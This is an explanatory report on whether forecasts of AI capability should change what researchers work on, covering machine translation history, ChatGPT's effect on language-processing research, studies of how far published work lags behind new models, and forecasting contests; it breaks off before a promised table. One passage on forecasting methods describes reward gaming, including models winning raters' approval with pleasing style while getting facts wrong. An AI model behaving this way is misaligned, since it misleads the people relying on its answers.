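# Immediate usefulness and future impact in AI research: should forecasts of capability change what researchers work on?

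## What is the question, and where does it come from?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) choose projects that take months or years, and the systems they work on change in the meantime. A method that beats every available system in January may do worse than an ordinary commercial one by December. Some researchers think they should forecast what future systems will be able to do and choose their work accordingly. Others would rather solve the problems people have with today's systems, and do not think even a good forecast is a reason to stop. The disagreement affects technical work, such as training methods, software and tests, as well as research on safety and policy. It matters most for commitments that are hard to undo, such as a doctoral topic.

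### Bob, and what Zhong drew from his case

Ruiqi Zhong's short essay *Predicting the Future to Plan for Our Research* sets out both sides of the question. It dates from about the middle of 2023 (a footnote gives download figures for June of that year). Zhong was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and also worked for a time at the AI company Anthropic. The essay opens with an invented student, Bob.

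Bob works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Four years ago he set out to develop methods for a single task. It might be relation extraction (finding out from a text who works for whom) or sentiment classification (deciding whether a review is favourable). Then language models, general programs not built for Bob's task, began to do it with decent accuracy without being adapted to it. Bob stopped competing with them and looked for prompts, the instructions a user types in, that would make them do his task better. When he finished a few months later, he found that a large company had proposed a general prompting method that outperformed his.

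Real researchers have shared the fictional Bob's worry. Two days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, Willison (2023) quoted a researcher in Bob's field who asked, "What's the point of my research when GPT-4 can do it better?" By 2026 the worry had spread well beyond language processing. The mathematician Daniel Spielman (2026), in *The Big Reset in Mathematics*, reported that three problems he had expected to think about over the next few years had all been solved within two weeks. Phillip Isola (2026), in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, told doctoral students that new methods in their field are often out of date before they are published.

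Zhong made two main claims. The first is that researchers who can accurately predict the future can plan work with more impact, and that those who do not plan may miss important opportunities. Three cases from the recent history of language processing illustrate this. The second claim is that systematic methods of prediction, such as polling people from different backgrounds, do better than intuition, which tends to reject unconventional predictions that may turn out correct. The second claim supports the first less than it seems to, because Zhong's case for planning depends on accurate predictions, and a systematic method could beat intuition and still be wrong most of the time.

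The essay ends with three caveats, and this report is about the first. Zhong wrote that being able to predict the future "does not mean that you have to optimize ...", since "there is also value in making current methods immediately useful". Another caveat is that a researcher who expects somebody to solve a problem soon may still have good reason to work on it. Zhong told readers who already have the expertise that "you are the best person to work on it". The remaining caveat is that research need not aim at impact at all. Many great researchers follow curiosity, and some of their work turns out to matter anyway. Bernhard Riemann, for example, did not know that his geometry would shape the theory of relativity half a century later.

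Zhong wrote one sentence on the caveat about immediate impact and did not say how valuable it is to make current methods useful, or how to weigh that against planning ahead. In this report, *immediate usefulness* is the benefit that research brings to people using the systems that exist when the researcher finishes it. *Future impact* is the benefit it brings through systems or situations that do not exist yet. *Present-driven research* is work that people choose because it solves a problem with today's systems, and *forecast-driven research* is work that people choose because of what they expect AI systems to do later.

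### Why general models keep improving

Bob lost out to programs that got better at his task without anyone working on his task. How that can happen takes some explaining.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word (in practice, every word fragment) that could come next in a text. It runs on a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of connected processing units, where each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. Developers train the network in two stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the resulting "base model", for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

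Pre-training is usually measured by the loss, which is the average, over a text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss, expresses the same thing in a more readable form. Lower is better for both. A model that gives every actual next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely words.

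More data and more computation lower the loss. A larger network can store more patterns, a larger body of text contains more of them, and training a larger network on more text takes more computation. These patterns matter to Bob because predicting varied text well requires learning a good deal about grammar, facts and how arguments develop. For example, a hotel review that opens with a complaint about the plumbing will probably end in a low score, so a model that predicts hotel reviews well has learned some sentiment classification. The same training run has also improved it at thousands of other things.

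Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes this point about the whole industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki grants that developers use a variety of methods, but holds that most of these harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Bob's prompts were a harness of that kind too. If researchers make a harness for one task, the next general model may need a different one, or none.

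According to Bengio and colleagues, advances for most of the past decade came largely from bigger training runs. Since early 2025, a growing share has come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Better methods also achieve more with the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year, developers need about six times less training computation to reach the same level of capability.

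The improvement has not slowed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models from one company, and on their ability to predict code, so it is a weak guide to the next five years. It is still a problem for anyone whose plans assumed the pace of 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic (2026) writes that planners can also use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The loss does not capture what post-training adds.

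### Benchmarks, forecasts and agendas

Bob knew from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, that the general models had overtaken him. Benchmarks let researchers compare methods built in different places and years. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems all score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's estimate, reports that most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months.

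Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": results on pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. If a general model beats Bob's method on the benchmark, his published numbers are obsolete, but the model may still not meet the needs of the hospital or newspaper that wanted the task done. There may be months of useful work in finding out whether it does and fixing what goes wrong.

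A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Much talk about the future of AI does not qualify. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who in 2024 invited readers to write down their own predictions, contrasts the claim that AI can never reason with the claim that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. Only the claim about Go can turn out plainly false. Carlini also wants predictions to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time. At the start, Bob needed a forecast such as "There is a 60 per cent chance that within four years a general language model not trained specifically for relation extraction will match the best specialised system on the standard benchmark." He could then have thought about what to do in either case.

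He would have had to reconsider his research agenda, the set of questions that a person or group means to pursue over several years. An agenda usually outlives any one project on it. If a general model overtakes a classifier, a researcher whose agenda is "how do people express opinions in text?" can drop the classifier and carry on more easily than one whose agenda is the classifier itself. Isola similarly tells students who fear that a five-year plan will stop making sense that their job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, and that if it moves they can move with it.

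### A belief, a goal and a project

In arguments about forecasting and research, it is easy to confuse a belief about the future with a goal or a choice of project. Suppose Bob, in his first year, is certain that general models will do his task well in four years. Evidence will prove that belief right or wrong, but the belief doesn't determine what he wants. He may want to help a hospital that has ten thousand unread comments from patients, in which case he should build his classifier at once and expect to throw it away later. He may want to influence the systems that will exist in four years, and then a dataset that their developers could use looks better than a classifier. Or he may want to understand how sentiment works in language, in which case the forecast hardly affects his choice of project.

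Bob's choice of project depends on the belief and the goal, but also on what he is good at and what other people are already doing. Zhong's remark about expertise is relevant here.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone made a similar distinction for research on AI ethics and society in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). Some disagreements about priorities are empirical, such as how fast AI will progress, how severe a problem is, or whether anyone can do useful work on it now. Others are normative, such as whether people have a special duty to those alive today or to the worst off. Someone who prioritizes the worst off will probably study AI's effects on social justice, whatever they think about the certainty or scale of other risks.

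People who miss this difference argue past each other, as in an example from Prunkl and Whittlestone. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never based his argument on such systems coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important and tractable it was to work on the risk at the time, so a better survey about dates would not have settled their disagreement.

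### Near and far, in two senses

Prunkl and Whittlestone mainly objected to the words "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers had come to use as the names of two camps. They found that the labels mixed up four things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects on society are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. All four are matters of degree. Only the first two, which concern time, matter here. *Near- or long-term capabilities* refers to the systems a researcher studies, from those in use now to much more advanced ones, and *near- or long-term impacts* refers to when the consequences arrive.

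Research on present systems can address distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that unjust decisions by algorithms already in use may have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and that applications that need large amounts of data may permanently change what people regard as private. They placed most of their own research in this category and thought that the field had neglected it, partly because the habit of sorting everything into two camps had obscured it.

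They were writing about social questions, but the distinction also applies to technical work. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, is an example. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it on translation, a task that already had plenty of users. Bengio and colleagues recount that it significantly improved translation, then speech and image recognition, and eventually led to the most advanced general models. One should not make too much of a famous success picked out in hindsight, since a great many translation papers from those years had no such impact, but it does show that the same piece of research can have both immediate usefulness and enormous future impact.

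Immediate usefulness and future impact can compete for a researcher's limited time. An afternoon spent making a current model work for a hospital can't be spent preparing for the models of 2030. The practical question is how to divide the time when no single project serves both goals well.

### The positions people take

One answer is to choose research directions that will benefit as AI becomes more capable. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, urged young researchers to do this in a talk at Stanford in June 2026. According to Huxiu's Chinese report of the talk, *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he reasoned that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about ten-million-fold in a decade, and that a single prompt to a general model may soon outdo two years of a researcher's work. The directions he recommended include AI safety and AI for materials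 discovery and weather modelling, some of which would also help people now.

Isola defends work that is useful now. To a student who works on cancer diagnosis and has heard that AI will cure cancer in *N* years, Isola replies that *N* years is a lot of lives, that "there's value in the present", and that *N* might be 10*N*. This reply combines the goal of helping people now with doubt about the forecast, and someone could accept either without the other.

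A third option is to wait, on the grounds that next year's systems will do the job better or more cheaply. Isola's students raise this option too, and the answer they get is that reaching next year's systems might require this year's work. The last option, from Zhong's closing caveat, is to follow curiosity without planning for impact. Researchers who choose it can ignore capability forecasts more safely than anyone else, at least until a model answers the question they were curious about.

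## How often does AI progress overtake research already under way?

Bob's whole field has had much the same experience twice, in machine translation in 2005 and far more widely in 2022. Both times a company showed that a general method, with enough text and computing power, could beat techniques that academics had refined for years. People who were there have described both episodes. In 2026 several researchers tried to measure how far published work on AI lags behind the newest systems. Their estimates are large, though they did not all measure the same thing.

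### Franz Och's slide, 2005

Franz Och, who had already co-invented some of the main methods of machine translation, joined Google in 2004 and gave an invited talk at a translation workshop the following year. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the talk from the memory of a co-author who attended. Och showed a bar chart of accuracy against the amount of training text. Accuracy rose by about the same step each time the text doubled, and it kept rising up to a system that Google had trained on well over a trillion words, using more than a thousand processor cores.

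The audience reacted badly. Professors expected to lose grants they had already applied for, and doctoral students wondered what their half-written dissertations were now worth.

A translation system of that period had two parts. Given an Arabic sentence *x*, it searched for the English sentence *y* that maximized Pr(*y*) × Pr(*x* | *y*). Pr(*x* | *y*) came from a translation model, which was trained on texts that existed in both languages and estimated how likely the Arabic sentence was as a translation of the English one. Pr(*y*) came from a language model, which estimated how plausible the sentence was as English by counting short runs of words, called n-grams. Because the language model could be trained on any English text, while the translation model needed texts in both languages, Google could enlarge the language model almost without limit.

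Much academic work at the time tried to give translation systems some knowledge of grammar. This helped when there was little training text, and Google tried promising techniques at full scale. But when Google's system was retired, it was still essentially a table of phrases and their translations, and the work on syntax and meaning had had no lasting effect on it. Saphra and colleagues suspect that researchers had been too optimistic that gains on small datasets would carry over to large ones.

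Work on data kept its value much better. Google's new system launched with only Arabic and English because most language pairs had too little translated text, and more English text could not make up for that. Before and after the launch, researchers collected proceedings of the European Parliament and the Nunavut legislature in Canada, translations of the Bible, and sentences in many Arabic dialects. Work on evaluation also kept its value. The usual score was BLEU, a formula that counts the phrases a translation shares with a human one, and Och himself was calling for a better measure in 2005.

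Academics even caught up with the companies in large-scale translation, though it took eight years. Large commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English for several years after Google's launch. University groups narrowed the gap by pooling their resources and sharing open-source software, and in 2013 one of them won convincingly on modest hardware. The win depended on KenLM, a software library efficient enough to run very large n-gram models on ordinary machines. The diminishing returns shown by Och's curve had also helped the universities. Each further step in quality required twice the text, and so either twice the hardware or a wait for better hardware. Well-funded groups therefore looked for quicker gains elsewhere while everyone else's computers improved.

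Within about two years of the academics catching up, translation systems based on neural networks were winning the annual competitions, and in 2016 Google switched to one. Research on the older statistical methods, in which the academics had reached parity, soon faded. A group had already built a neural network into a translation system in 2006, but the idea did not spread much until 2014, when graphics processors had made such networks much easier to train. Anyone ranking projects by their results in 2006 would have ranked that one low.

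Saphra and colleagues tell this history partly to encourage worried researchers, and they admit that nobody in 2005 could have foreseen how the gap would close. Today's gap may also be harder to close. Between 2005 and 2013, ordinary hardware doubled in power roughly every two years, which was enough to close the earlier one. The computation that goes into leading language models has been doubling in less than a year, so a university lab that waits for cheaper chips can fall further behind.

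### ChatGPT, 2022

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language-processing researchers for a 2025 oral history, and several said that AI progress had begun to overtake their field's research well before ChatGPT. In October 2018 Google released BERT, which broke records on many language tasks, and Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, remembers people dropping many projects as a result. In 2020 Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to OpenAI's GPT-3 and tried it on the subjects of recent students' dissertations. It seemed to him that work that had taken a student five years could be reproduced in a month.

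OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, says that another group often ends a single project by reaching the result first, but ChatGPT ended "entire types of research". At a large conference a week later, people asked each other what was left to work on. Nazneen Rajani, who had just given a keynote there, learned from a manager at the AI company Hugging Face that it had dismissed part of its research team. The rest would either build general models or train them to follow instructions.

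Doctoral students had the least room to adjust. According to Liam Dugan, a student at Pennsylvania, those who had already started their dissertations had to change direction sharply, because in many areas there was nothing left to do intellectually except apply the language model. Some formed support groups. Nobody Dugan knew left, but a few stopped trying very hard.

The researchers disagree about how much of their field's work ChatGPT made obsolete. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to work extensively on sentiment classification, one of the tasks Bob might have chosen, and says that questions the field once thought central have become peripheral. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen isn't worried, because she thinks nobody has solved the problem of language. They may both be right. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed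 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, some of whom described tasks or even the whole field as solved. When asked what that meant, most narrowed the claim, saying that systems can solve a dataset or a benchmark, but rarely or never the problem behind it.

New research problems also appeared. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India recalls that the first plan for Indian languages was to let a model work in English and put a translation system in front of it. But a math problem about dividing a key lime pie, once translated into Hindi, is still about something most Indians have never heard of. Bali became interested in how to build models that could adapt such examples to a culture, a question that hardly arose before models were good enough to use.

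Quanta's interviews leave little doubt that AI progress in 2022 ended a lot of research. They can't show how much, since the magazine chose whom to interview and nobody counted the abandoned projects. Gururaja and colleagues describe a pattern that helps explain whose work is overtaken. After an important paper, many groups rush to apply the new method to different tasks. Their interviewees found these projects easy and likely to succeed, but also obvious, with a growing risk that someone else would publish first. Once the easy gains are gone, more researchers study the method's flaws or look for alternatives, and occasionally an alternative starts the cycle again. By this account, such shifts happen every few years, which is about the length of a doctorate.

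### Why built-in knowledge wins early and loses later

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) offered an explanation of why AI progress keeps overtaking research already under way. A researcher who wants a better system this year has a fixed amount of computing power, so the natural approach is to build in what people already know about the subject instead of having the system discover it. This works, and it is satisfying. But the amount of computation available grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. A general method that can use the extra computation keeps improving, while the hand-built knowledge stays as it was.

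Sutton writes that two kinds of general method, search (trying many possibilities) and learning from data, seem to improve without limit as computation grows. Many chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

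A small model shows when the lesson matters to somebody choosing a project. Suppose a method with built-in knowledge starts *A* points ahead of a general one on some test. Each time the available computation doubles, the general method gains *g* points and the knowledge-based one gains *k*. If a doubling takes *d* years, the general method catches up after

*T* = *A* × *d* / (*g* − *k*) years.

In an invented example, one method leads a more general one by 9 points, but each doubling of computation adds 4 points to the general method's score and only 1 to the other's. The general method catches up after three doublings. If computation doubles every two years, the lead lasts six years, longer than many doctorates. If it doubles every six months, the lead lasts eighteen months, and a student whose thesis depends on it is in trouble by the second year. Faster growth in computation can therefore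 turn a sound choice of topic into a poor one, even if the method is just as clever.

Sutton's argument could fail if *k* is as large as *g*, because the general method would then never catch up. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an example of this kind in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton about a week later. The convolutional networks that transformed image recognition have a piece of human knowledge built in, that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need vastly more computation. Sutton concedes in his essay that modern vision systems use convolution. So general methods mainly overtake the kind of built-in knowledge that stops helping as systems grow. It is hard to tell in advance whether a piece of knowledge is of that kind, and the translation researchers who worked on syntax evidently could not.

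Brooks also had a broader complaint, that human ingenuity has moved to another part of the job. People have to collect and label the millions of images a network learns from, design the network and work out how to train it. This fits the history of translation fairly well, since the work on data and evaluation outlasted the work on grammar. It is a weaker objection to Sutton than Brooks supposed, because Sutton recommends general methods and does not say that they need no people. Brooks also expected slowing progress in chips to make ever larger computations impractical. That has not happened so far, as Sohl-Dickstein's figure for the growth of the largest training runs shows.

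*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the dispute over scale and built-in structure, criticizes most of that dispute for relying on assertion and isolated demonstrations. Sutton argues from historical examples, and there are many to choose from. On the other side, Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio hold that systems need suitable built-in assumptions to deal reliably with situations unlike their training data. They list candidate assumptions but, according to the review, do not test whether current systems already have them.

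Two other papers suggest where specialised work may remain useful. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) recommends building in expert knowledge where a system has to wait so long to find out whether an attempt worked that it cannot make millions of attempts. It proposes splitting the search into the stages a human expert would use, each of which gives an answer sooner. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes knowing about a subject from specialising in it. Developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if they build it for proteins. On that view, Bob's mistake was to rely on his own insights about sentences, and training a general model further on his hospital's comments might have been a good project.

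### How far published work lags behind

We can't tell from stories of upheaval how often AI progress overtakes ordinary research. The 2026 studies measure how old or how weak the models were in papers that test or use language models.

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They then placed the models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale where GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from that of the best model publicly available at the time of testing. In the 12,668 papers where they could do this, the median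 gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points for each later year of publication.

The size of the gap is uncertain because fewer than one in five papers include the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor normally assumed that the other papers' tests took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap grew each year under every assumption they tried, so the trend is more certain than the size of the gap.

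Progress made while researchers were working also doesn't account for the whole gap, which compares models on the day of the test, before writing and review. In 4,014 papers, the researchers could have used a stronger model from the same family, released at about the same time as the one they chose. Price and access may explain many of those choices, but the study did not measure the reasons.

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with some standard, many of them medical. For each publication, Gabashvili calculated how old the newest model tested was when the publication appeared online, and checked whether the model's maker had already released a successor.

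| Year of publication | Median age of newest model tested | Share appearing after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97.0% |

The 97 per cent is 690 of the 711 publications from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor. The figure for all four years together is 91.1 per cent. The share is almost bound to be high when companies replace their models every few months, because even a fast team needs longer than that to test, write and publish. It does not measure how much better the successor was at the task.

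Gabashvili's more useful result is that most of the delay comes before submission. Among the 545 journal articles with sufficiently complete dates, the newest model tested was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after a successor to that model was released, 80.6 per cent had also been submitted after the release. Faster peer review would therefore have a limited effect. Preprints, which are made public before any journal has reviewed them, test newer models, with a median age of 218 days against about 505 for journal articles. Part of that difference exists before peer review starts, so people who post preprints may work faster or pick newer models.

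Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models that scientists use as tools, for example to classify documents. Of the 108,514 papers in the study that cite these models, 22,504 used the model they cited. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stays at or above half of its peak, and estimated it by fitting a curve that rises and then falls to each model's yearly counts. Among the 57 models with a visible peak, each additional year in release date was associated with a 23 per cent shorter lifespan and a 27 per cent shorter climb to the peak. If the rate is constant, a model released three years after another has about 46 per cent (0.77³) of the earlier model's lifespan.

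The estimate for recent models rests on very little data. The counts are yearly and stop at the end of 2025, so a model from 2023 has only three, and a curve of the kind Trišović used can pass exactly through any three points. Leaving out models that are still gaining users may also make recent lifespans look too short. When Trišović checked for this by requiring longer periods of observation, the decline in lifespan became only slightly weaker. It seems likely that use of a given model now fades faster, but the exact percentage is less reliable. A model's year of release also predicted its lifespan far better than its size, design or openness did, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by choosing the right model.

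Carlo Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026, with help from an AI model whose suggestions Iacono verified. The median age of the newest model in each was 281 days. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model already had a successor from the same family, and only three clearly included a repeat of any test on a newer model. Iacono picked the papers for variety, so these figures don't show how common outdated models or repeated tests are in general.

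Research also ages in a more practical way when a company switches off the model it used. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of medical papers and found 8,931 uses of a specific model in 5,242 publications. In about 42 per cent of those uses, the model's owner had withdrawn it by the time of publication or was due to withdraw it within two years. After that, nobody can rerun the experiment exactly unless the model is open and someone has kept a downloaded copy.

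### An old model does not make a finding false

Gringras and Salahshoor point out that findings about an older model, such as GPT-4, can remain true of that model after better ones appear. They also checked whether testing old models made researchers too pessimistic. If it did, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. They found no clear difference. The negative conclusions may no longer hold, since nobody repeated the tests, but this result is evidence against dismissing them as products of old technology.

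The wording of a finding often goes out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model the researchers tested. In Iacono's invented example, "Large language models achieve 68%" may be false before the paper is in print, while "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will still be true in ten years.

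### What ages quickly and what lasts

Scores, rankings and claims that AI cannot do something go out of date fastest. On a well-known test of fixing software faults, OpenAI reported 33.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 74.9 per cent for GPT-5. The set-ups differed, but nobody choosing a tool after GPT-5 came out should have relied on the lower score. Iacono has proposed a sensible but as yet untested list of results that need checking after each major release. Scores, rankings and claims about what AI cannot do are at the top, together with a product's cost, its speed and the requests it refuses. Patterns of error, which may persist even when the score changes, are further down. Below them are findings about people, such as whether students trust a system or how a clinic changes its routine around it.

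Prompting tricks probably belong near the top as well. A prompt that raises one model's score exploits quirks of that model, which the next model may not share. Several of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed already considered such work minor in early 2023, and one described it as "just poking at the model". But researchers' low regard for the work is weak evidence that it will soon be obsolete, and none of the 2026 studies tracked individual prompts from one model to the next.

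Data stays useful longer than methods do, because a new method usually needs it as much as the old one did. Text in a language with few written records is just as scarce after a better model comes out. Test data is an exception. Published questions can end up in the training text of later models, which may then do well because they have seen the answers. Even without such leaks, benchmarks become saturated as models approach the maximum score.

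An evaluation method can outlive any particular set of questions. In 2006 researchers measured a translation by how much a human translator had to correct it, which makes sense whether the system uses a table of phrases or a neural network. BLEU, a score based on matching phrases, was more closely tied to the systems of its time. Critics pointed out as early as 2005 that it might favour systems that translated phrase by phrase. Saphra and colleagues expect evaluation to become harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtle or unusual, so they recommend working on it to researchers who lack large computers.

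Explanations and general regularities can last longest, if they are not too closely tied to one system. Och's slide showed equal gains for each doubling of text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found a very similar relationship in neural language models, which work on quite different principles from the system Och described. McCoy warns, however, that much current research explains the behaviour of particular commercial models whose training data nobody outside the company can see, and he thinks this has made researchers "LLM-ologists" more than scientists. An explanation of why one model fails at a task may not apply to the next model.

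A result can be useful even if it soon goes out of date. A hospital choosing between this year's models needs this year's scores, even if they will be useless in two years. But research is at risk when it takes longer to finish than its results stay useful. This is a problem for a five-year thesis made up of comparisons that date quickly, but not for a single comparison that takes three weeks. Some quick projects also produce results that last. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers rapidly put together a collection of Haitian Creole text for translation systems, and text like that can still help train systems that nobody had imagined at the time.

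## How well can capabilities be forecast over the length of a research project?

A researcher who plans ahead needs to know what AI systems will be able to do when the project ends, which may be a year away for a paper and four or more for a doctorate. Forecasters have made scored predictions over such periods since about 2019. Some of their one-year forecasts have been very good, but those for three or four years ahead have mostly been far too cautious.

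### Zhong's three methods

Zhong suggests three ways to do better than intuition. One is to take successful toy demonstrations seriously, even if they look hand-picked. OpenAI's February 2019 paper on GPT-2 included some results on few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model does the next one. The results were weak, and most language-processing researchers ignored the idea until GPT-3 made it work. Someone in Bob's position could have suspected from those results in 2019 that general models would eventually do his task.

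Another way to forecast capabilities is to ask people whose biases differ. Zhong calls this the Delphi method, although a full Delphi study has several rounds in which experts see each other's answers and revise their own. Researchers at the leading companies know what the newest systems can do, and their choice of projects offers clues even when they can't talk about it. But they have a motive to exaggerate, and people within one company tend to believe the same things. Academics are more careful about the limits of current systems, but they hear about new results late. They also tend to overstate how hard their own problem is, because an easy problem would make their work look less important. As a student surrounded by academics, Zhong sought out people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two ideas from the companies shaped Zhong's early research: that AI systems would be general-purpose, and that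 people would use them on tasks so hard that even experts could not reliably tell whether the answer was right.

The last method is to borrow lessons from related fields. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying things and collecting rewards. Researchers in that field have long known about reward gaming, where the program scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Before 2021, few academics in language processing thought this concerned them, because their models were too weak for reinforcement learning to beat imitation of human examples. Then developers began training models to win the approval of human raters. A model could earn that approval with a pleasing style while getting its facts wrong, much as one would have expected from reinforcement learning.

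These are sensible habits, but all three examples are predictions that came true. Zhong doesn't say how many demonstrations and analogies led to wrong predictions. The methods don't produce dates either. Bob could have used them to work out that a general model might take over his task, but not whether that would happen in two years or ten. Zhong also warned that unconventional predictions attract attention, which tempts people to be "impressive rather than calibrated". The best protection against this is to have somebody score the forecasts later.

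### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check both their confidence and their accuracy.

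One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had helped to build. The best system at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7 per cent on MATH and 57.1 per cent on MMLU. The results were 50.3 and 67.5 per cent, both outside their 90 per cent ranges. They had expected about 52 per cent on MATH in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. Systems nearly reached that score three years early, which would have misled a doctoral student who relied on the forecast.

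The other two forecasts were much closer. Systems scored 75.3 per cent at recognising actions in videos, slightly above the forecast of 73.0, and 66.6 per cent at recognising pictures altered to fool them, slightly below the forecast of 70.4.

Timing made the error on MATH look worse. The 50.3 per cent came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7 per cent. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. Scores on a single benchmark can jump when a well-equipped group decides to work on it, so someone with a good sense of the trend can still be badly wrong about a particular date. But timing doesn't account for the error in the forecast for 2025. Small prizes and an interface that limited how much uncertainty people could express may have hurt the forecasts, but they probably weren't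 the main problem. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026, without those limits. They had given only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3 per cent by then.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts with the results for June 2023, which were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts, made in July 2022, were slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU, but both results fell comfortably within the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did a little better. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in the summer of 2022 was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining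 the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2 per cent. Two benchmarks are a small sample, but the forecasters who did well had evidently followed recent results, and at least some of those who did badly had not.

A larger tournament in 2022 tested forecasts over a period closer to the length of a doctorate. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the scores later reached on MATH, MMLU and a reading-comprehension test, while superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability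 of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

### Much better forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict scores on five benchmarks a year later. Epoch AI analysed the answers from all 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, typically five years or less, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives the best score at the time of the survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the result. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

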